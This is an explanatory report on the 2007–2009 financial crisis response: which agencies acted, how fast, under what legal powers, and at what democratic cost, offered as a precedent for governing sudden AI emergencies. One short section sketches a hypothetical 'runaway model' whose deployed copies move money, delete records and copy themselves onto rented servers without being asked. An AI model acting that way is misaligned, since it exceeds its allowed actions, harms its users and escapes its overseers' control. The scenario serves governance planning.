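# The 2008 financial crisis response as a precedent for AI emergencies: fast action by expert agencies and its democratic cost

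## Which agencies fought the 2008 crisis, and how independent were they?

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 was the worst banking crisis since the Great Depression. It began with losses on American mortgages and peaked in September and October 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and lenders on both sides of the Atlantic stopped trusting almost every large financial firm. Central banks, deposit insurers and finance ministries responded with loans, guarantees and purchases of bank shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They made many of these decisions overnight or over a weekend, and most of the officials who made them were unelected.

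Some writers on AI governance treat the 2008 response as a model for a sudden AI emergency because a few specialists with money and legal powers acted within days, much faster than a legislature usually moves. Critics of the bailouts object that unelected experts chose whom to save. Whether 2008 shows that expert agencies can handle sudden emergencies, and how much democratic control is lost when they do, depends partly on what went wrong in the banks and partly on who the experts were and who could overrule them.

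### How falling house prices became a run

In the early 2000s, American lenders gave many mortgages to people with weak credit. Banks bundled the loans into bonds, sold many of the bonds to investors around the world and kept others. House prices peaked in 2006, then fell. Borrowers who could neither repay nor refinance defaulted, the bonds lost value, and outsiders could not tell which firms held the worst ones.

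What turned these losses into a panic was the way the holders had paid for the bonds. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and makes loans that take years to come back. By 2007 firms that were not banks did much the same thing without depositors. Investment banks borrowed overnight through "repo", an arrangement in which a firm sells a bond and promises to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. Other companies issued commercial paper, which is an IOU that falls due within weeks or months. Money market funds, which savers treated much like bank accounts, supplied a good deal of the cash. Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt (2018), in *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government’s Response*, write that such non-banks had come to rival ordinary banks as a source of credit, while the government's emergency tools still dated from an age when panics happened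 at bank counters. (The three were the top lawyers at the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed and the US Treasury during the crisis, so they are describing, and defending, their own work.)

In a run, many short-term creditors withdraw at once. Even those who think the firm is sound have a reason to leave early, because others may withdraw first and leave nothing for them. Creditors may also run because they have good reason to doubt the firm, and the legal scholar Judge (2019), in *Guarantor of Last Resort*, thinks this is often the case. Since the 1930s, deposit insurance had largely removed the motive to run for ordinary American savers, but repo lenders were uninsured, as were investors in money market funds until the middle of the panic.

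### Liquidity, solvency and the lender of last resort

A firm is liquid if it has the cash to make payments when they fall due, and solvent if it owns more than it owes. It can be one without the other, but a shortage of cash can quickly make a solvent firm insolvent.

A hypothetical firm has $10 million in cash and $90 million in mortgage bonds. It owes $95 million, including $70 million borrowed overnight, so its net worth is $5 million. One morning, lenders owed $40 million refuse to renew their loans. The firm pays out its cash and must find another $30 million by evening. If it can get only 80 cents on the dollar in a quick sale, it must sell bonds it valued at $37.5 million to raise the money, and the $7.5 million loss wipes out its net worth. If a central bank lends it the $30 million instead, it keeps the bonds and survives.

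| Situation ($ million) | Cash | Bonds | Debts | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 10 | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| Run, and the firm dumps bonds at a 20% discount | 0 | 52.5 | 55 | −2.5 |
| Run, and a central bank lends 30 | 0 | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| Run, and a central bank lends 30, but the bonds are really worth only 80 | 0 | 80 | 85 | −5 |

The fire sale also hurts firms that had not faced a run. Firms that hold similar bonds now have to explain to their own lenders why the bonds are worth more than 80 cents, and the run spreads. As firms sell their assets, credit to ordinary businesses and households shrinks.

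A central bank acts as a lender of last resort when it lends to sound but cash-short firms that nobody else will lend to. The English journalist Walter Bagehot made the classic case for this role in *Lombard Street* in 1873, and central bankers have condensed his advice into the rule that, in a panic, they should lend freely to solvent banks, against good collateral, at a penalty rate. Judge points out that economic historians cannot find that exact formula in the book, but Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, regularly invoked it to defend his actions. The collateral protects the central bank against loss. The penalty rate discourages firms from borrowing unless they have to, which limits moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else is expected to bear the loss.

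The rule is hard to apply because a central banker cannot easily tell during the run whether the firm is solvent. Hardly anyone is trading the bonds it holds, so they could be worth $90 million or $80 million. If the lower figure is right, the firm is still bankrupt after the loan and has only swapped one creditor for another. For an earlier article, *The First Year* (2016), Judge read the transcripts of Federal Reserve meetings from August 2007, when the crisis began, to September 2008. She argues that when cash stays scarce despite repeated central bank lending, the usual cause is a lack of capital or information, and that more lending alone can let the underlying problem grow. In her view, the Fed could have used those thirteen months to learn more, and it had no attractive options left by the time Lehman failed.

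The distinction also determines who has to act. A central bank can fix a cash shortage by itself. Restoring a firm's net worth means giving it money that may never come back, and in a democracy that normally requires elected politicians to act. According to Alvarez and colleagues, no American agency had the power to put capital into even an ordinary bank when the crisis broke out, whereas Britain, France and Switzerland could. Congress granted that power only in October 2008, when it created the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP).

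### Who the agencies were

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the American central bank. Its seven-seat Board of Governors in Washington oversees twelve regional Reserve Banks. The New York Reserve Bank deals directly with Wall Street and ran most of the emergency lending. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and winds up failed banks. The US Treasury is the finance ministry. Britain had the same division between the Bank of England and the UK Treasury, whose head is the Chancellor of the Exchequer. The European Central Bank (ECB) lent to banks across the euro area, but the euro area had no common treasury, so each national government had to rescue its own banks.

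Politicians could control some of these bodies much more than others. The Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2023) defines independence as greater autonomy from the President or Congress and some insulation from party politics. An agency can have a lot of independence in one respect and little in another. Lawyers who study central banks look at whether a minister can give the institution orders, how secure its leaders are in their jobs, and whether it controls its own money. The table applies those tests to the law as it stood in 2008, with the most independent body at the top.

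| Body | Who appoints its leaders | Who can dismiss them | Where its money comes from | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | Euro-area governments, jointly | The EU's Court of Justice, for incapacity or serious misconduct, at the bank's own request | Its own earnings and capital from national central banks | No government; only a change to the EU treaties |
| Federal Reserve Board | President, with Senate consent, for 14 years | President, but only "for cause" | Its own earnings, outside the federal budget | Congress, by passing a law |
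| New York Fed | Its own directors, with the Fed Board's approval | Its directors or the Fed Board | Its own earnings | The Fed Board |
| FDIC | President, with Senate consent; six-year terms for three of the five board members | No grounds in the statute; presidents rarely tried | Premiums from the banks it insures | Congress, by passing a law |
| Bank of England | The Crown, on the advice of the Prime Minister and Chancellor, for five years | The Bank's own governing board, for unfitness, long absence or bankruptcy | Its own earnings; the UK Treasury owns its shares | UK Treasury, by formal direction |
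| US Treasury | President, with Senate consent | President, at will | Congress | President |
| UK Treasury | Prime Minister | Prime Minister, at will | Parliament | Prime Minister and cabinet |

The treasuries in the last two rows employ many specialists, but a politician or a politician's appointee makes the decisions. Henry Paulson, the US Treasury Secretary, was a former head of the bank Goldman Sachs whom President George W. Bush had chosen and could fire. Alistair Darling, the UK Chancellor, was an elected member of Parliament. Technocratic agencies, where appointed specialists make most of the decisions, could lend and issue guarantees, but the treasuries bought the bank shares in both countries. The 2008 response was therefore a joint effort, and only part of it can count as evidence about what independent experts do when left alone.

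### Independence on paper and in practice

The usual argument for independence is that specialists make better technical decisions when they do not have to worry about the next election, especially decisions that are unpopular now but useful later. The Congressional Research Service also notes that elected officials have less control over independent agencies, and that the firms these agencies supervise may gain influence instead. The New York Fed is the clearest candidate for that second problem. Private banks own its shares, and although shareholders do not manage it, in 2008 they elected six of the nine directors who chose its president.

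The Fed was also closer to the White House than its formal rules suggest. A governor who serves a full 14-year term will outlast any president, but most leave early. One study in the survey found that presidents managed to appoint a majority of the members of independent commissions 90% of the time. In March 2008 the Fed Board had two empty seats, and Bush had appointed all five sitting governors. Bernanke had previously chaired Bush's Council of Economic Advisers. Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed through the worst of the crisis, became Treasury Secretary under Barack Obama in January 2009. These ties suggest that the central bankers and the politicians belonged to a fairly small circle and could agree quickly, though they don't show that the Fed took orders.

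In Britain the law gave politicians more power over the central bank than they used. In the autumn of 2007 the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, thought the Bank of England was too slow to lend. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (Salib and Skinner, 2020) quotes his memoirs, in which he recalls asking whether "there was a way of forcing the Governor's hand". Since 1946 the Treasury had been able to direct the Bank in the public interest after consulting the Governor. From 1998 a separate power covered monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", though any such order would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approved it. No government had used either power by the time Salib and Skinner wrote. Ministers could also put pressure on the Governor, Mervyn King, because he was up for reappointment in 2008. Prime Minister Gordon Brown agreed to keep him only with some reluctance.

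The US Treasury had no comparable legal power over the Fed, and presidents who wanted to influence interest rates did so informally. Salib and Skinner conclude from this contrast that a narrow override, with conditions set in statute and legislative oversight, may protect a central bank better than no override at all, because it makes political pressure public. Their evidence is thin, since nobody has tested the British powers in practice. The argument is still relevant to AI, because it implies that a legislature can arrange for both speed and political control in advance.

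The law on agency independence has changed since 2008. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the President can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will too. *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump* (Gargano, 2026) lists the FDIC among the agencies directly affected.

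The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5–4 to uphold the rule that a president may remove a Fed governor only for cause, and added that the governor must first receive notice and a hearing. Lisa Cook, the governor Trump tried to fire, would have been the first Fed official removed by a president since the central bank's creation in 1913, according to the South China Morning Post's *Supreme Court rejects Trump’s bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026). The majority relied on the fact that the earliest national banks of the United States were also independent of the President. For now the Fed is the only exception to the general rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). A new American AI regulator with power to issue binding rules would have no such history, and Congress probably could not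 give its leaders the job security that Bernanke had.

### What would count as an AI emergency

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes, or is about to cause, severe harm faster than ordinary lawmaking can respond. Large job losses spread over several years would not qualify, even though they could do more damage than many emergencies, because a legislature would have time to debate them. Most concerns about sudden AI harm fall into three hypothetical cases, each involving a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

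In the runaway model case, a company has released a model that can operate computers for its users. Copies of it start taking harmful actions that nobody asked for, such as moving money, deleting records and installing themselves on rented servers. The company can still cut off the copies it hosts, but thousands of businesses and several hospitals now depend on the model, so shutting it down would also do harm.

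In the infrastructure attack, a criminal group or a hostile state uses an AI system to find flaws in the software that runs a power grid or a payment network, and exploits them faster than engineers can repair them. The model is doing what the attackers want, and most of its other users are doing nothing wrong.

In the leaked model case, no harm has occurred yet. Someone steals and publishes a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and testers discover that it can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer cannot recall the copies, so anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model even if the developer shuts down its own service.

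## What did the authorities do, and how fast?

The crisis began on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds invested in American mortgage bonds. Over the following year, central banks lent more cash, for longer, to more kinds of borrower. Most of the largest commitments came within one month, from 15 September to 14 October 2008.

### August 2007 to August 2008

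In August 2007 the Fed began to offer banks loans of up to 30 days instead of overnight, but many banks did not take them. Alvarez and colleagues explain that borrowing from the central bank can make a bank look desperate and drive away the customers it is trying to keep. Four months later the Fed got round this problem with the Term Auction Facility, which auctioned a fixed sum of credit to many banks at once and let their bids set the interest rate. It announced the facility on 12 December and held the first auction five days later, on 17 December, according to *Timeline of Federal Reserve Emergency Actions, December 2007–June 2010* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

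In Britain the mortgage lender Northern Rock ran short of cash. On 13 September 2007 the public learned that the Bank of England would support it, and the next day depositors withdrew £1 billion. *Bankers' Trust*, a history of cooperation between central banks, describes this as the start of the largest English bank run in a century. On 17 September the Chancellor promised that savers would lose nothing, which ended the queues. The government nationalised the bank five months later.

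Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five big Wall Street investment banks, told officials on the evening of Thursday 13 March 2008 that it might not have the cash to open the next day. On Friday morning the Fed approved a loan to keep it open until the weekend. By Sunday night the bank JPMorgan Chase had agreed to buy Bear Stearns, and the Fed had committed $30 billion against Bear's assets and created a facility for overnight loans to the other big investment firms. New York Fed staff spent much of the next six months watching the four remaining investment banks, and later gave this as one reason they had paid less attention to the insurance company AIG.

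### AIG, from a warning on Friday to a loan on Tuesday

American International Group (AIG) sold insurance in more than 130 countries, and its insurance businesses were mostly profitable. Its trouble came from two sidelines. One unit had sold credit default swaps, contracts that promised to cover losses on bonds backed largely by mortgages. When those bonds lost value or AIG's own credit rating fell, AIG had to give its customers cash as collateral. AIG's insurance subsidiaries also lent out securities for cash and put much of it into mortgage bonds. The borrowers could return the securities and demand their cash within days, but the bonds took about five years on average to pay out. AIG was therefore vulnerable to the same kind of run as a bank.

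No regulator knew the full extent of AIG's problems. GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011) traces what each one knew and when. State insurance regulators found losses in AIG's securities lending in the autumn of 2007. The Office of Thrift Supervision, the group's federal supervisor, had doubts about its credit default swaps at the same time but did not tell the states. Neither contacted the Fed before the summer of 2008. New York Fed staff followed AIG through public information, and in a memo of 2 September they called its cash position precarious.

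Accounts differ on how clearly AIG asked for help. Robert Willumstad, its chief executive, told GAO that he had described the cash problem to Geithner at the New York Fed on 29 July and asked to borrow. In *Starr International Company, Inc v. USA*, a suit by AIG's shareholders, the judge found that Willumstad had only asked whether AIG could borrow if the need arose (Wheeler 2015). In both accounts, Geithner discouraged the idea. An appeals court later held that the shareholders had no standing to bring their main claim (Justia, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, 2017), but the judge's findings remain the most detailed account of the rescue.

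On Friday 12 September Willumstad told Geithner that AIG needed money urgently, but nobody knew how much. GAO collected estimates of $20–40 billion from that Friday and $35–124 billion from Sunday. The highest figure assumed the worst case, in which every short-term creditor left in the same week. Over the weekend at least fourteen private firms and funds looked at AIG and found about $30 billion between them. Two of them told GAO that such a deal would normally take at least four weeks.

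Fed officials avoided getting involved with AIG, partly because they were busy with Lehman and partly because they feared that hinting at public support would discourage private funding. AIG asked them for help at least five times in about a week. GAO found only one quantitative analysis of whether AIG's failure would endanger the financial system. Staff had concluded that AIG was not systemically important, but they did the analysis before Lehman went bankrupt. They never finished a written recommendation on whether to lend.

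Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September. Rating agencies downgraded AIG the same day, which meant it needed another $20 billion. Late that morning Geithner asked JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs to arrange a $75 billion private loan, with fifteen institutions lending $5 billion each. The attempt had failed by that night. Wheeler attributes the failure mainly to the bankers' belief that AIG needed tens of billions more than it was worth.

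On Tuesday morning Geithner, Bernanke and Paulson agreed in a conference call that the Fed should lend to AIG. The five Fed governors then voted unanimously for a loan of up to $85 billion. That afternoon Geithner told Willumstad that AIG's board had two hours to accept and that Willumstad would lose his job. The directors met at about 5 p.m., with bankruptcy as their only alternative. They tried to bargain with the New York Fed in a ten-minute call, but officials refused to change the terms and set a deadline of 8 p.m. All but one director voted to accept.

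Willumstad signed a signature page with nothing attached, and AIG faxed it to the New York Fed at 8:44 p.m. The final terms went out seven minutes later. The Federal Reserve Board (2008) announced the loan at 9 p.m. At 11:25 p.m., AIG's directors issued a statement describing AIG as a solid company with a liquidity problem (reproduced in Insurance Journal, *AIG Statement on $85 Billion Federal Reserve Loan*, 2008).

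The Fed's lawyers had started from the terms of the failed private loan, but the price rose overnight. The table uses GAO's figures. Libor was the benchmark rate for loans between banks.

| Term | Private plan, 15 September | Fed loan, 16 September | Fed loan as revised in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum amount | $75 billion | $85 billion | $60 billion |
| Length | 18 months | 24 months | 5 years |
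| Interest on money borrowed | Libor + 6.5 points | Libor + 8.5 points | Libor + 3 points |
| Charge on money not borrowed | None | 8.5% | 0.75% |
| Up-front fee | 5% | 2% | Not applicable |

The first two versions of the contract and the November version treated Libor as at least 3.5%, so the original interest rate could not fall below 12%. AIG would have owed about $7.2 billion a year even if it had borrowed nothing. AIG also pledged most of its assets and gave up 79.9% of its shares. Officials told GAO that they wanted harsh terms to make AIG repay quickly, but they could explain only the increase in the basic interest rate. The New York Fed's lending staff thought the rate was far too high for a firm they were trying to save.

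The New York Fed made four stopgap loans to AIG between 16 and 19 September, before the two sides signed the full agreement on 22 September. The governors had approved taking warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price and carry no votes until used. Before signing, the government's side replaced these with preferred shares, which carried votes from the day AIG issued them. According to Wheeler, the governors never voted on that change.

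Officials decided on the first loan within about four days of AIG's private warning, but they badly underestimated how much the company would need. AIG had used almost half the credit by 25 September, and its borrowing peaked at $72.3 billion on 22 October. On 6 October the Fed approved another $37.8 billion to deal with AIG's securities lending. On 10 November the Federal Reserve Board (2008) announced the easier terms in the table, along with a Treasury purchase of $40 billion of AIG shares. By the spring of 2009 the Fed and the Treasury had made $182.3 billion available.

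### The run on money market funds

While AIG's directors were preparing to meet on 16 September, another run was well under way, this one on the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund. Such funds promised savers, without a legal guarantee, that a share would always be worth $1. Reserve Primary had about $62 billion, including $785 million of Lehman's debt. A total loss on that debt would have cost about 1.3 cents a share if spread over all investors. But anyone who left early could still collect a full dollar. If investors had withdrawn $40 billion at that price, those who remained would have lost about 3.5 cents a share.

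Investors started asking for their money back as soon as Lehman filed. By mid-morning on Monday the fund's bank, State Street, had stopped advancing it cash. By Tuesday afternoon investors had asked for about $40 billion, far more than the fund could pay. After 4 p.m. the fund announced that the Lehman debt was worthless and that its shares were worth 97 cents. Only one other money market fund, a small one, had ever fallen below $1 a share.

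Within about a week, investors withdrew more than $300 billion from other funds that lent to companies and banks, without waiting to find out what those funds owned. They moved most of the money into funds that held only government debt. To raise cash for the withdrawals, fund managers sold commercial paper and stopped buying more. Companies that relied on it to pay for wages and supplies could borrow only for a day or two at a time, if at all. In a lecture that Wheeler quotes, Bernanke later said the market had gone "into shock".

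Officials had less warning than they had with AIG, and responsibility was just as divided. The Securities and Exchange Commission regulated money market funds but had no money to lend them, and it collected reports on their holdings only once a quarter. The Fed could lend but did not supervise the funds. The Treasury had about $50 billion in the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had created in 1934 to steady the dollar.

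On the morning of Friday 19 September, less than three days after the Reserve Primary Fund's announcement, the Treasury and the Fed introduced two programmes. With President Bush's approval, the Treasury offered to guarantee money market funds in return for a fee. If a participating fund failed to pay $1 a share, the Treasury would make up the difference, using up to $50 billion from the stabilization fund. Money market funds held more than $3 trillion, so $50 billion could have covered a loss of less than 2% across all of them. Officials were relying on the guarantee to stop the run, as deposit insurance does, without the Treasury having to pay.

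The Treasury announced its guarantee of money market funds on 19 September 2008, before it had worked out the details. Bankers complained that large depositors would move their money to these funds, because the guarantee was unlimited while bank deposit insurance then stopped at $100,000. That Sunday the Treasury limited the guarantee to balances that investors already held on 19 September. Funds could not apply to join until 29 September.

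The Fed's programme supplied the cash. Suppose a fund had to repay investors that day but nobody would buy its $100 million of commercial paper. A bank could borrow $100 million from the Fed, buy the paper from the fund and pledge it as security. When the paper fell due, the bank would collect the money and repay the Fed. If the issuer defaulted, the Fed would take the loss. The programme opened on Monday 22 September and had lent about $150 billion within two weeks.

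But it covered only commercial paper backed by specific assets, and many companies issued paper backed only by their promise to pay. On 7 October the Fed announced the Commercial Paper Funding Facility. It would lend to a new company, which would buy three-month paper directly from the issuers. Purchases began on 27 October, almost six weeks after the run started. By December the Fed's balance sheet had grown by $1.4 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Turmoil*.

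### Dollars for fourteen foreign central banks

The money market funds had also been lending to European banks, many of which had bought American bonds with short-term dollar loans. The ECB could do little for a French or German bank that could not renew those loans, because it can create euros but not dollars. The Fed supplied dollars through swap lines, agreements under which it exchanges dollars for another central bank's currency and both sides later reverse the exchange.

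Suppose the euro is worth $1.40. The Fed sends the ECB $14 billion and receives €10 billion. The ECB lends the dollars to banks in the euro area and takes collateral. After 84 days the two central banks swap back at the original exchange rate, and the ECB adds interest, which at 3% a year comes to $98 million. The repayment is the same even if the euro has fallen to $1.25 by then. If a French bank defaults, the ECB bears the loss and still owes the Fed the full amount. The Fed would lose money only if the ECB failed to pay, and the Fed would then keep the €10 billion, worth $12.5 billion at the lower exchange rate.

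The Fed set up its first two swap lines in December 2007, with the ECB and the Swiss National Bank. On 18 September 2008, during the money market run, it authorised lines for Japan, Britain and Canada. It added Australia, Denmark, Norway and Sweden later that month, and New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Mexico and Brazil in October. On 13 October the Fed removed the limits on what the ECB, the Bank of England and the Swiss National Bank could draw, and it removed Japan's limit a day later.

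*Bankers' Trust* puts the total for the Fed's swap lines at nearly $600 billion and calls the network the Fed's largest single effort of the crisis. The largest swap with the ECB was $170.9 billion, in October 2008. Terms were stricter for South Korea, Singapore, Mexico and Brazil, which needed fresh permission to use their lines and could take no more than $5 billion at a time. The Fed turned down at least seven other countries: Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey. *Bankers' Trust* argues that personal trust between central bankers helps to explain who received a line and on what terms. Much of its evidence comes from interviews with the central bankers, who may overstate how much their friendships mattered, but transcripts of Fed meetings support parts of the account. The temporary lines closed in February 2010, and some reopened that May, according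 to the Federal Reserve Board's *Credit and Liquidity Programs and the Balance Sheet*.

### From loans to bank shares, 7 to 14 October

By early October, banks on both sides of the Atlantic had access to enormous loans but still would not lend to one another, because they doubted each other's solvency. Congress passed TARP on 3 October, at the second attempt, but Britain acted on the solvency problem before the United States did.

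On Tuesday 7 October the chairman of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), then one of the largest banks in the world, telephoned Alistair Darling at a meeting in Luxembourg to say that the bank would run out of money that afternoon. The Bank of England kept it open with a secret loan. It had been lending secretly to another big bank, HBOS, since the start of the month. The two loans together peaked at £61.6 billion on 17 October, and the public did not hear about them until November 2009.

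The UK Treasury had been working on a wider plan, which it published before markets opened on Wednesday 8 October. The government would buy up to £50 billion of bank shares and guarantee about £250 billion of new bank borrowing. The Bank of England would make at least £200 billion available by lending banks government bills, which they could easily turn into cash, against assets they could not sell. The package dealt with solvency as well as liquidity, which the American programmes had not yet done. On 13 October ministers announced that the government would invest £37 billion in RBS, HBOS and Lloyds TSB, which was taking over HBOS.

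Also on 8 October, the Fed, the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada and Sweden jointly cut their interest rates by half a percentage point, and the Swiss central bank cut its rate too. It was the first coordinated cut in history and made front pages around the world. *Bankers' Trust* judges that it did little to calm markets and that the swap lines mattered more.

Paulson had presented TARP to Congress mainly as a way to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. Buying shares was quicker because officials did not have to price thousands of different bonds. At 3 p.m. on Monday 13 October, Paulson, Bernanke, Geithner and the FDIC's chair, Sheila Bair, met the heads of nine large banks at the Treasury. Paulson asked the banks to sell the government a total of $125 billion of preferred shares, from $2 billion at State Street to $25 billion each at Citigroup, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. The talking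 points officials had prepared for him included a warning that if a bank declined, its regulator would require it to take the money anyway. By evening all nine had signed a short form with the amount written in by hand.

The next morning the Treasury opened the programme to other banks, with $250 billion in all. The FDIC announced that it would guarantee, for up to three years, most new debt that banks issued before the end of June 2009. It would also insure in full the accounts that businesses use for payrolls and bills. A participating bank could now tell its lenders that it had more capital and that the government guaranteed its new bonds.

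### What took hours, weeks and months

The table shows when each problem became acute, when officials announced a remedy and when the remedy started to work. For AIG, the first date is when the company privately warned the New York Fed.

| Measure | Problem acute | Announced | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term Auction Facility | 9 August 2007 | 12 December 2007 | 17 December 2007 |
| AIG loan | 12 September 2008 | 16 September | 16 September; full contract 22 September |
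| Guarantee of money market funds | 16 September | 19 September | Applications from 29 September |
| Fed loans to buy the funds' paper | 16 September | 19 September | 22 September |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Mid-September | 7 October | 27 October |
| US purchases of bank shares | Mid-September | 14 October | First payments 28 October |

Officials could act within hours when they needed only a vote, a telephone call or a public promise. They could also send money within hours if the borrower was a single company with no other choice. Measures that needed new contracts, a new legal entity or an act of Congress took weeks, although a credible promise could hold off further damage for some of that time, as it did for the money market funds.

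The authorities spent most of the months before AIG's rescue finding out what was wrong. On 11 February 2008, a New York Fed memo noted large losses on AIG's credit default swaps. In May, the New York Fed's staff planned a meeting with AIG's federal supervisor to learn more, but they didn't hold it until 11 August, five weeks before the rescue. One lesson GAO drew was that regulators could relieve the time pressure of a future crisis by compiling in advance the information they would need.

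## Where did the legal power to act come from?

The Fed could lend AIG up to $85 billion after a single vote because Congress had given it the power in 1932 to make emergency loans. As Alvarez and colleagues stress, a government agency, unlike a private company, may do only what the law permits, so every rescue in 2008 needed a statute that authorized it. Officials often had to rely on a statute Congress had written for a different problem, and their lawyers had to argue that it covered the new one.

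### What the law allowed in 2008

The government had few legal powers to act. The President could close all the country's banks by declaring a bank holiday. The Securities and Exchange Commission could halt trading on the stock exchanges, but it could not lend to a failing investment firm. The Treasury controlled the Exchange Stabilization Fund. The FDIC could take over a failing bank, normally in whatever way cost its insurance fund least, though the systemic risk exception let it depart from that rule when the whole system was in danger. But this power covered only deposit-taking banks, which Bear Stearns, Lehman and AIG were not.

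The Fed's everyday lending power also covered only deposit-taking banks. Section 10B of the Federal Reserve Act lets the regional Reserve Banks lend to them at any time, against collateral. Another section restricts how much of that money a bank can pass on to other companies in its group, so the Fed could not fund Citigroup's securities business by lending to Citibank. Until October 2008, section 13(3) of the same Act was the only power that could be used to help non-banks in trouble.

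### Section 13(3), condition by condition

Section 13(3) allowed the Fed Board to authorise a Reserve Bank to "discount" notes. Discounting a note means paying cash now for a written promise of a larger payment later, which amounts to making a loan. The table lists the 2008 conditions, based on the text quoted in *Starr International Company v. United States* (2017), the Federal Circuit's appeal ruling in the AIG shareholders' lawsuit.

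| Condition | What the law required in 2008 | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower | Any individual, partnership or corporation | No judgement needed |
| Emergency | "Unusual and exigent circumstances" | Fed Board |
| Vote | At least five governors in favour | Fed Board |
| No other lender | Evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks | Reserve Bank |
| Security | Notes "indorsed or otherwise secured" to the Reserve Bank's satisfaction | Reserve Bank |
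| Interest rate | A rate set "with a view of accommodating commerce and business" | Reserve Bank, subject to the Fed Board |
| Other terms | Any further limits the Fed Board chose to impose | Fed Board |

The Fed needed nobody else's consent, and it had a good deal of discretion in applying every test except the number of votes. Menon (2026), in *Clarity Before Crisis*, complains that Congress never defined "unusual" or "exigent" or set a threshold for either. The Fed's lawyers read the words as describing the economy rather than a particular borrower's situation, as Congress and President Herbert Hoover had in 1932. The Fed's own regulations added one more test, that refusing the loan would harm the economy.

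The condition about other lenders was meant to stop the Fed from competing with private banks. For a single company, a failed search for private money was enough evidence, and AIG had spent a weekend in unsuccessful talks with banks and investors. In programmes used by hundreds of firms, checking every borrower was impractical, so officials relied on market-wide evidence such as shrinking volumes and rising interest rates.

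The condition on security mattered most. To "indorse" a note is to sign it as a guarantor and promise to pay if the borrower does not. To secure it is to pledge collateral. The clause set no minimum value for the collateral, but Alvarez and colleagues infer that the Reserve Bank had to believe, on reasonable grounds, that it would be repaid in full. They argue that Congress authorised credit, and that money handed over without a real prospect of full repayment is partly a gift.

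That reading is sensible, but the history does not clearly support it. An earlier proposal would have given the same power to another government lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, and required loans to be "fully and adequately" secured. Section 13(3) does not include those words, which could mean that Congress wanted a looser test.

### From a vegetable farmer to Wall Street

Congress passed section 13(3) in July 1932, near the bottom of the Great Depression. Hoover urged the Fed to start lending at once, and the Board issued instructions within five days. Over the next few years the Reserve Banks lent only about $1.5 million in all, to borrowers that included a vegetable farmer and a typewriter manufacturer. In the 1960s the Fed offered to use the power for savings associations, but their crisis passed before it made a loan. When the governors voted on Bear Stearns in March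 2008, the Fed had not lent under section 13(3) for more than seventy years.

The original clause was much narrower than the one officials used in 2008. Until 1935, when Congress began requiring only one or the other, a loan had to be both endorsed and secured. The notes also had to be of a kind that banks could bring to the Fed, which meant notes that financed farming, industry or commerce. Lacker (2024), in *From the "Lender of Last Resort" to "Too Big to Fail"*, traces this restriction to the "real bills" doctrine. According to that theory, a central bank could never create too much money if it lent only against short-term bills from real sales of goods.

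Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Reserve Bank, explains why the theory was wrong. The same goods can generate several bills as they pass from one merchant to the next, and a bank that borrows against a "productive" bill can lend the cash to a speculator. Even so, the restriction stayed in section 13(3) for almost sixty years and kept securities firms from borrowing under it, because dealing in shares and bonds did not count as commerce.

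In response to the stock market crash of 1987, Congress repealed the requirement in 1991 so that the Fed could lend to securities firms. Senator Chris Dodd said at the time that the change would give the Fed flexibility if "the overall financial system threatens to collapse". Congress had therefore approved emergency loans to Wall Street seventeen years before the 2008 crisis, though it set no limit on their size.

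### Four ways of stretching the law

The loan to Bear Stearns nearly failed because too few governors of the Federal Reserve Board were available to vote. The law required five votes, but on the morning of Friday 14 March 2008 the Board had two empty seats, and one of the five sitting governors was travelling and out of reach. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, however, Congress had added a clause for emergencies in which fewer than five governors were available. It allowed those who could be reached to approve a loan if they were unanimous and found that immediate action was necessary. The four available governors approved the loan 4–0 under this clause.

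Officials had first planned an ordinary loan to JPMorgan's bank, which would pass the money on to Bear Stearns. This might have avoided the vote. But Bear Stearns owned all the collateral, and JPMorgan's bank would owe nothing if Bear Stearns defaulted. The Board therefore decided that Bear Stearns was the real borrower and that the stricter rule, section 13(3), applied.

They relied more heavily on legal form when JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns but did not want some of its assets. The New York Fed created Maiden Lane LLC, a special purpose vehicle, which is a company set up to buy and hold particular assets with borrowed money that its owner does not have to repay. The New York Fed lent it most of the price of the unwanted assets. JPMorgan lent the rest and agreed to be repaid only after the Fed had been repaid in full. The Fed used the same structure twice for AIG, with AIG in JPMorgan's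 place. The last column of the table is calculated from the loans.

| Vehicle | Fed loan | Private loan, repaid last | Loss on the assets that would use up the private loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiden Lane (Bear Stearns) | $28.8 billion | $1 billion | 3.4% |
| Maiden Lane II (AIG) | $19.5 billion | $1 billion | 4.9% |
| Maiden Lane III (AIG) | $24.3 billion | $5 billion | 17.1% |

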